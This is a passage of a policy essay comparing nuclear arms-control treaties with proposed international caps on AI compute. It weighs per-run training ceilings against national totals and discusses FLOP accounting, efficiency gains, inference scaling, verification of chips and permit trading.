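| Full capacity attributed to every chip | START I | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Actual use, declared and sampled | New START | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Use as the state defines it, here training only | SORT | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |

Under a ceiling of 10²⁷, the same country would be at more than three times the limit, somewhat over it, or at a third of it.

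Attributing capacity would require the least of inspectors, who would count chips and multiply by each type's speed without needing to know what the chips were doing. The MIRI draft supplies a unit for this, the H100-equivalent, under which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It also treats broken or retired chips as START I treated old launchers, counting them as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Attributing capacity would overcount most countries, and it could not show whether anyone had broken a per-run ceiling.

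That would require governments to declare what their chips did. Under the MIRI draft, they would submit a register of their clusters, with the number, type and location of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and report each training run above 10²² FLOP before it began. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to tell training from inference. Later, tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might do some of this monitoring.

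New START's inspectors needed to check only a small sample of missiles, but missing a single violation would matter more under a per-run ceiling. If a country carried out one forbidden run on one of its 100 declared clusters, inspectors who visited ten at random in a year would have a 10 percent chance of choosing that cluster. Scher and colleagues think nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once, so their draft requires inspectors to approve every run above 10²² FLOP instead of sampling.

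Under the SORT method, each government would decide what counts as its use of computing power and announce a total. One might count every operation its chips performed, while another counted only the final training run of each model and left out experiments and failed attempts. Their totals would be as hard to compare as the American and Russian warhead totals were in 2009.

### What is one FLOP, and what is one run?

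Even an exact record of every operation would leave room for argument, because computers store numbers in formats of different lengths. A shorter format is less precise but lets a chip do more operations per second. The H100's figure of 989 trillion operations per second is for the 16-bit format. The MIRI draft measures chip performance by multiplying speed by the length of the number, so a chip with the same score would do about 1,978 trillion operations per second in an 8-bit format. A rule that attributed the 16-bit speed to every chip would then count only half the operations of a country that trained in 8-bit, somewhat as START I undercounted bomber weapons.

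Scher and colleagues handle this by counting the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If equivalence is proportional to bit length, 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit count as 10²⁴ and the same number in 32-bit count as 2 × 10²⁴, so nobody gains by switching to a shorter format. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defines FLOP as 32-bit operations only, which, read literally, would leave out training in shorter formats.

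Defining a single training run is harder still. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²² FLOP of post-training, stop, and repeat this the next month. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft do not specify whether the two amounts count together. A developer could also use 10²⁵ FLOP to generate training data with an existing model, then train a new model on that data with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which generating data does not do. Inspectors would have some protection, since they would see the training data and could refuse methods that are not on an approved list.

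In the *Keep the Future Human* appendix on accounting, Aguirre counts data preparation, fine-tuning and the other computations that contributed to a model toward its training total. If another AI model produced some of the data, the computation behind that model's output counts too, and so on back to a point where a human made a significant change. This would catch both tricks, but inspectors would need records of every earlier step, perhaps from several companies and countries, and would have to decide what counts as a significant human change.

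### A limit that loosens by itself

A warhead counted in 2018 was about as destructive as one counted in 2011, but a FLOP becomes more useful every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues, using a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, put the improvement at about a factor of three per year. The table shows how this would affect a per-run ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

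| Years after setting the ceiling | Run at the start that 10²⁴ FLOP now equals | Ceiling needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after publication. By then, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model about as capable as one trained with between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. If a compute treaty took 40 months to enter into force, as START I did, a run at its ceiling would by then produce a model that would have needed nearly 40 times as much compute when the treaty was signed.

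Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed to about a seventh, according to the same 2024 estimate. MIRI says that more recent data show progress much faster than three times a year, but gives no figure. If the rate were ten times a year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow in two years what had required 10²⁶.

An annual aggregate cap also loosens as training becomes more efficient. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, an annual allowance of 10²⁷ covers ten such models. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the same allowance covers 90 two years later. Provided that a sublimit keeps individual runs small, this loosening, unlike that of a per-run ceiling, does more harm by increasing the number of models than by making the best one more capable.

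Governments could lower the ceilings on a schedule, as START I lowered its limits in stages over seven years. But if the 10²⁴ ceiling fell threefold each year, it would reach 10²² in a little more than four years, and 16 H100s can do that much computation in a week. Inspectors would then have to look everywhere for half-million-dollar clusters, and a few years later for ordinary computers. For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but are necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

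Without limits on research, somebody would have to keep revising the thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto it. Arms limits stayed about as strict when American and Russian negotiators failed to agree on new ones, but a FLOP ceiling would become about 10 percent looser every month that American and Chinese officials failed to agree on a new one. A government that wanted a weaker limit would therefore only have to keep refusing to change it.

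## Should a compute cap let each side choose its own mix?

Inspectors could check a single national total like SORT's fairly easily, but it would let a country use its whole allowance on one very large training run. If other governments fear that run most, they need at least one sublimit within the total. Whether they need more sublimits depends largely on how dangerous a model can become when its owner uses more compute to run it.

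### The case for a single total

Countries start with different amounts of computing power. Chan told a U.S. House committee in written testimony that American export controls and a lack of capital leave Chinese AI companies short of computing power. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A country with few chips might want to concentrate them on a few training runs, and a country with many might want to sell AI services around the world. If a treaty fixed the shares for training and inference, one of them would have to reorganise more than the other, and a cap on only the total avoids a dispute over this.

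Freedom to mix also leaves fewer numbers to argue about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training runs above a particular size, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference among groups that all want to restrict advanced AI. American and Chinese negotiators would presumably find it harder still to agree on separate numbers for training, post-training and inference than on a single total. The nuclear record gives this argument limited support, since the United States and Russia negotiated START II, with its strict sublimits, about as quickly as SORT.

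Categories also go out of date. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more computation in pre-training. That September, OpenAI announced o1, a model that also improved with more post-training and more computation for each answer. A treaty signed in 2023 with a sublimit on pre-training alone would have missed both. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) raises the same problem about domestic regulation. Companies now combine several models with other software, so the risks depend partly on that software and the computing power that runs it, and rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date. A cap on total compute would cover a new technique from the first day, although it also weakens over time because researchers keep learning to do more with each FLOP.

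### Checking chips without seeing the work

An inspector can check a total without learning what a country computes. Christoph (2026) points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already track chip use by the hour to bill customers. Electricity use provides another check. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the 80,000 chips that could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would draw about 80 megawatts. Inspectors who knew the number of chips and their power consumption could calculate an upper bound on the computation without seeing any code or data.

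Sublimits require more verification, because inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checking that nobody has undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly distinguishes finding chips from verifying that known chips are not performing a large training run.

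Companies and governments will resist such checks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects them to worry that inspectors or special features on chips would expose their data and software to spies. He thinks engineers could develop ways to check chips without exposing these secrets, and that the remaining worries would be no worse than those governments accepted in nuclear arms control. New START's inspectors could count reentry vehicles hidden under covers, but nobody has yet shown an equivalent that would let a rival's inspector confirm the size of a training run and learn nothing else.

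Hidden chips would be a problem for either kind of limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Satellites can find most data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is large and distinctive. A program that searched satellite images found all the sites above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

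But hidden chips would weaken a per-run ceiling much more than a cap on total compute. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, which would add 12 percent to an allowance of 10²⁷. The same chips could do about 125 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the per-run ceiling in the MIRI draft. Even 1,000 hidden chips, which satellites would probably miss, could finish one such run in a month.

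This arithmetic suggests that a cap on the total can tolerate some cheating, as New START did, but that a low per-run ceiling can tolerate almost none. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that a country might succeed in hiding 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### One very large run

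The main argument for sublimits is that a country could comply with a limit on total compute and still do the most dangerous thing. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, AI companies could keep making their training runs five times larger each year for another one or two years, even if their supply of chips grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share of their chips. They could do the same under a frozen total. A company whose largest run took 4 percent of its compute could make that run 25 times larger before the run used up its whole allowance.

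START I put a separate ceiling on heavy missiles for a similar reason. The United States could drop that ceiling in SORT and New START partly because its submarines would survive whatever Russia built. A country with many moderately capable AI models would have no obvious equivalent protection against a rival with one far more capable model, and if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the country that built it would be in danger too. Nuclear arms control therefore gives less support for complete freedom to mix under a compute cap than SORT and New START seem to.

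Chips can also switch between training models and running them much faster than a country can add warheads to its missiles. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a company can use the chips that trained a model to run a large number of copies of it. Many chips can switch the other way as well. If 100,000 H100s switched from serving customers to training, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, whereas Russia would need months or years to load its missiles fully. Warheads stay on a missile long enough for inspectors to count them, but inspecting a data centre would show little about what its chips do a few days later.

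The switch is not always this easy. Ord explains that training works best when the chips are in one data centre, while a company can spread inference across many. A treaty could use this difference by limiting how quickly chips outside approved sites can exchange data. Koopmanschap and Barten found such restrictions in five of the eight proposals they compared. START I's rule on destroying old warhead platforms had a similar purpose. Limits on data exchange would become less effective if developers learned to train large models over slow links, which Koopmanschap and Barten list among the trends that make thresholds harder to maintain.

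A compute treaty with a single total would also need common counting rules, which SORT lacked. Without them, the United States might include the data centres that its companies operate abroad, while another government might count only chips on its own soil. Tracing chips to their owners, as Epoch AI did, would not settle which country should count them, because the owner and the data centre can be in different countries. New START let each side choose its own mix of forces but held both to the same counting rules, and a compute treaty could do the same.

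### More computation for each answer

A ceiling on each training run also has a large gap, because it doesn't count the computation used to run the model. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much computation to run a model on a task often helps as much as using three to ten times as much in pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much computation on each answer. A developer could therefore comply with MIRI's ceiling and get the performance of a model trained with a thousand times as much computation as the ceiling allows.

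Ord calls this a threat to the whole approach of regulating AI by training compute, but he also describes limits on how much extra computation helps. It helps most on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount. Developers were quickly extending that limit. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

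Later work supports the same conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that standard tests limit how much computation an AI agent may use, and that raising the limit changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are still useful for deciding which models to examine, but that governments also need rules for inference.

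A national total would count this computation, but it would limit the number of computation-heavy answers rather than the quality of each one. By Ord's rough figures, a model of GPT-4's size performs about 10¹⁵ operations to produce an answer of a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An answer that used 10,000 times as much computation would take 10¹⁹ operations, so a country allowed 10²⁷ a year could produce 100 million of them, or about 270,000 a day. That would restrict a government that wanted to replace much of its workforce with such a system, but would hardly affect one that wanted a few thousand answers about designing a weapon.

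Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model, when they can mostly leave inference alone. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when it runs, or that could do much of the work of AI research, Scher and colleagues say governments would also have to control inference, which would need more invasive measures. So the case for a treaty with only a per-run ceiling gets weaker the longer governments wait.

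Some methods also combine training and inference so closely that a limit on only one would miss part of the compute they use. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Starting with no knowledge of the game, the program played 25,000 games against itself, and before each move it called its neural network thousands of times to search ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the network better even without search, and repeated the process. Within 72 hours the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol.

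Ord does not know whether a similar loop would work for language models, and he lists several reasons it might stall. If it did work, much of the computation would go into playing games or solving problems, so a treaty that counted only the computation used to adjust the network would miss most of the run. Aguirre's rule would include the rest, because it also counts the computation used to produce a model's training data. A cap on a country's total computation would include it too, but only by leaving the country less for other uses.

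### A total with one ceiling inside it

Governments could compromise between SORT's freedom to mix and START I's detailed sublimits. SALT II combined an aggregate limit, a right to choose the mix and a few sublimits. A compute treaty on that pattern could set a national total on chips and one ceiling on the size of a training run, and let each country do as it liked within those limits. Few published proposals come close to this, though two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would also cap chip production.

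The total would add protection against a country that suddenly left the treaty. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that under their draft a government could keep its chips, break the agreement and build a superintelligence before others could stop it. They write that if countries gave up their chips and factories, a government might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They let countries keep their chips to preserve safe uses of AI, and they hope that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough.

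A ceiling on chips would fall between the two. The table shows how long a country would need to finish a forbidden run with different numbers of H100s running at 40 percent of full speed. It assumes the country could link them all, which would be harder with a million chips than with 10,000.

| Chips | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
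| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A country with a million chips could break a ceiling of 10²⁵ before other governments could meet to respond. With 10,000 chips, it would need about a month, and they might notice. A low cap on chips could therefore give warning of a violation, as START I's cap on throw-weight was meant to. But the table also shows that the cap would have to be around 10,000 chips, which is tiny for a country with a large AI industry. No major economy would accept that for a few weeks' warning.

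SALT II's inner ceilings were too high to change the Soviet force. A per-run ceiling above the largest runs that developers are planning would likewise change nothing, while the leading country would lose the most from a lower one. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

The ceiling could have exceptions. Article IV in a version of the draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, discusses letting the treaty's technical body supervise some training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord suggests a second threshold to cover smaller models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference, though he admits that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear. *Keep the Future Human* argues instead for hard limits that are as unambiguous as possible, because governments will want to be certain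 that their rivals are not cheating. Exceptions for supervised runs fit that aim better than Ord's second threshold, since an inspector would be present for each run.

Governments would also need a way to change the ceiling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. When the period ended, an organisation founded at the start would set conditions for developing AI safely. New START also had a fixed term, and no new limits were ready when it expired. The organisation Finke proposes would have years to prepare, but governments would still have to accept its conditions at the end.

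### Discounts for safer uses

A compute treaty could count uses that governments judge safer at less than their full FLOP, much as START I and New START discounted bombers. Christoph proposes a similar discount for companies. Developers would need permits for large training runs, and those with better safeguards and a lower risk of misuse, as judged by independent evaluators, would need fewer permits per unit of computation. He compares this with the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans.

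*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, suggests a way to shift the mix without prescribing it. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous. If companies passed a threshold, it would offer them incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running models for customers or developing new applications.

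The obvious discount for a compute treaty would be on inference, but it would be risky. Suppose inference counted at a tenth of its real FLOP. A country with an allowance of 10²⁷ could then own enough chips to perform 10²⁸ a year, if it used them only for inference. If it switched them all to training, it could do ten years' worth of permitted training in one year. New START's bomber rule avoided this danger because it discounted bombers, which inspectors could recognise and which could not be converted into missiles.

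A discount would be safer if it went to chips that are physically poor at training large models, for example because their connections are slow. Even then, governments would have to believe that inference is less dangerous than training. AISI's results and the prospect of AI systems doing AI research make that less certain than it looked in 2023. Christoph's version would also be difficult between rivals, because Chinese officials would not accept an American evaluator's judgement that an American model deserves a discount. They would want to judge for themselves or refuse the discount.

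### Trading between companies and years

Freedom to mix could go further if companies could buy and sell their allowances. Christoph bases his scheme on the European Union's market in carbon permits, which started in 2005. Regulators first issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. His cap would apply only to large training runs, so in nuclear treaty terms it is a sublimit without an aggregate. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) also proposes a market, mainly to encourage efficiency, reduce the environmental harm from AI and help universities and small companies that cannot afford much computing power.

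Trading within a country raises few problems for a treaty. Washington could let Microsoft buy part of Google's allowance, just as it let the Navy have most of New START's warheads, and other governments would have no reason to care as long as the country stayed within its total. Trading between countries would be new, since the United States and Russia never let each other buy unused warhead allowances. It would let a country with few chips earn money from its allowance, but it would also let a rich country buy the right to exceed the limit its rivals had agreed to.

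Permit trading suits carbon better than computation. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it, so a regulator need not care who buys the permit. The buyer matters more with computation, because one company with 10²⁶ FLOP can do more with a single model than any of ten companies with 10²⁵ each. If the largest developers could earn most from extra computation, they would outbid the others, and trading would concentrate computation in fewer, larger runs. A market in FLOP therefore needs a per-run ceiling more than a fixed allocation does. Christoph himself warns that developers might split up their work to stay below the permit threshold.

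Letting countries save unused allowance for later years would be worse. If training keeps becoming three times more efficient each year, 10²⁷ FLOP saved for two years could do as much training as 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP can now. A country could save for several years and then train a model its rivals had not expected the treaty to allow. Governments could offset this by cutting saved allowance by two thirds each year, but then hardly any country would bother to save.

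### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

START I, SORT and New START had to satisfy two countries that held most of the world's nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A compute treaty would therefore have to cover many countries soon after it began. That favours a per-run ceiling, because the same limit can apply to every country, whereas national totals would have to differ and each government would argue for a larger one.

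AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States could slow its own AI companies first and seek international coordination afterwards. This would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to copy or steal. President Bush similarly announced American warhead cuts before negotiating SORT, but Russia was cutting its own forces anyway, and it is not clear that China would slow down by choice.

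Unequal starting positions would also make totals harder to set. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly similar numbers of strategic warheads, so they could accept equal ceilings without either giving up much more than the other. Suppose one country has five million chips and another has one million. An equal ceiling of one million would make the leader give up 80 percent of its chips and the other country none. Cutting both by half would leave the leader with five times as many chips as the other country and make that ratio part of a treaty.

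The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits, allowing Britain and the United States more battleship tonnage than Japan, France or Italy. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites that treaty as an example of a country leaving an agreement and building what it wants while its former partners are still bound. It argues that AI makes both this and secret cheating easier, because verification is difficult and a country loses little by defecting. A per-run ceiling would avoid the dispute over ratios, but it would let the weaker country catch up, which the leader would probably see as a disadvantage.

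Unlike nuclear warheads, computing power also has civilian uses. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on a proposed treaty, compares closing a data centre under a US-China agreement with dismantling nuclear weapons under the START treaties. A government that destroys a silo loses only a weapon, but closing a data centre may also mean losing software, medical research and tax revenue. A strict national total would therefore sacrifice much more than a warhead limit does, while a ceiling on only the largest training runs would sacrifice comparatively little. This may be the main reason most AI proposals start with the kind of sublimit that START I added to its total.

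For civilian use, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn material from power stations into weapons, is the better nuclear comparison. Baker lists features that nuclear technology and AI chips share, including civilian and military uses for the same equipment, commercial secrets and the need for accurate national accounts. When the IAEA's inspections were being negotiated, countries without nuclear weapons worried that the checks would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers reassured them by accepting inspections of their own commercial plants. The United States and China might have to make the same offer to countries that worry about losing AI business.

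Nobody has yet tested verification for a compute treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while researchers have no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. That is a reason to limit chips and FLOP, which people can measure, rather than AI abilities. Because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, governments could track new ones from the factory more easily than they track nuclear material.

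In Baker's history of inspections, the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, but each replaced a weaker system, and some of those did fail. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to them. The agency got much stronger powers after that programme was discovered in 1991. Baker recommends starting AI verification in the same way, with a limited system that governments can strengthen later. This approach suits a cap on total compute, where early mistakes would usually amount to a few percent, much better than a strict per-run ceiling, where inspectors would have to catch every dangerous run.

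Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments could agree to slow AI without waiting for new technology. They propose that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Unlike a counter on a chip, auditors can ask questions, read records and notice when a team has stopped talking about its work. With that much access, they could check sublimits as well as totals. But they would see a rival country's most valuable commercial secrets, and they would not find a laboratory that nobody had told them about.

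Governments may also be less willing to pay for verification than they were during the Cold War. Baker notes that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the dangers of AI are still speculative. Opinion in the industry has shifted since he wrote that in 2023. In July 2026 over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.
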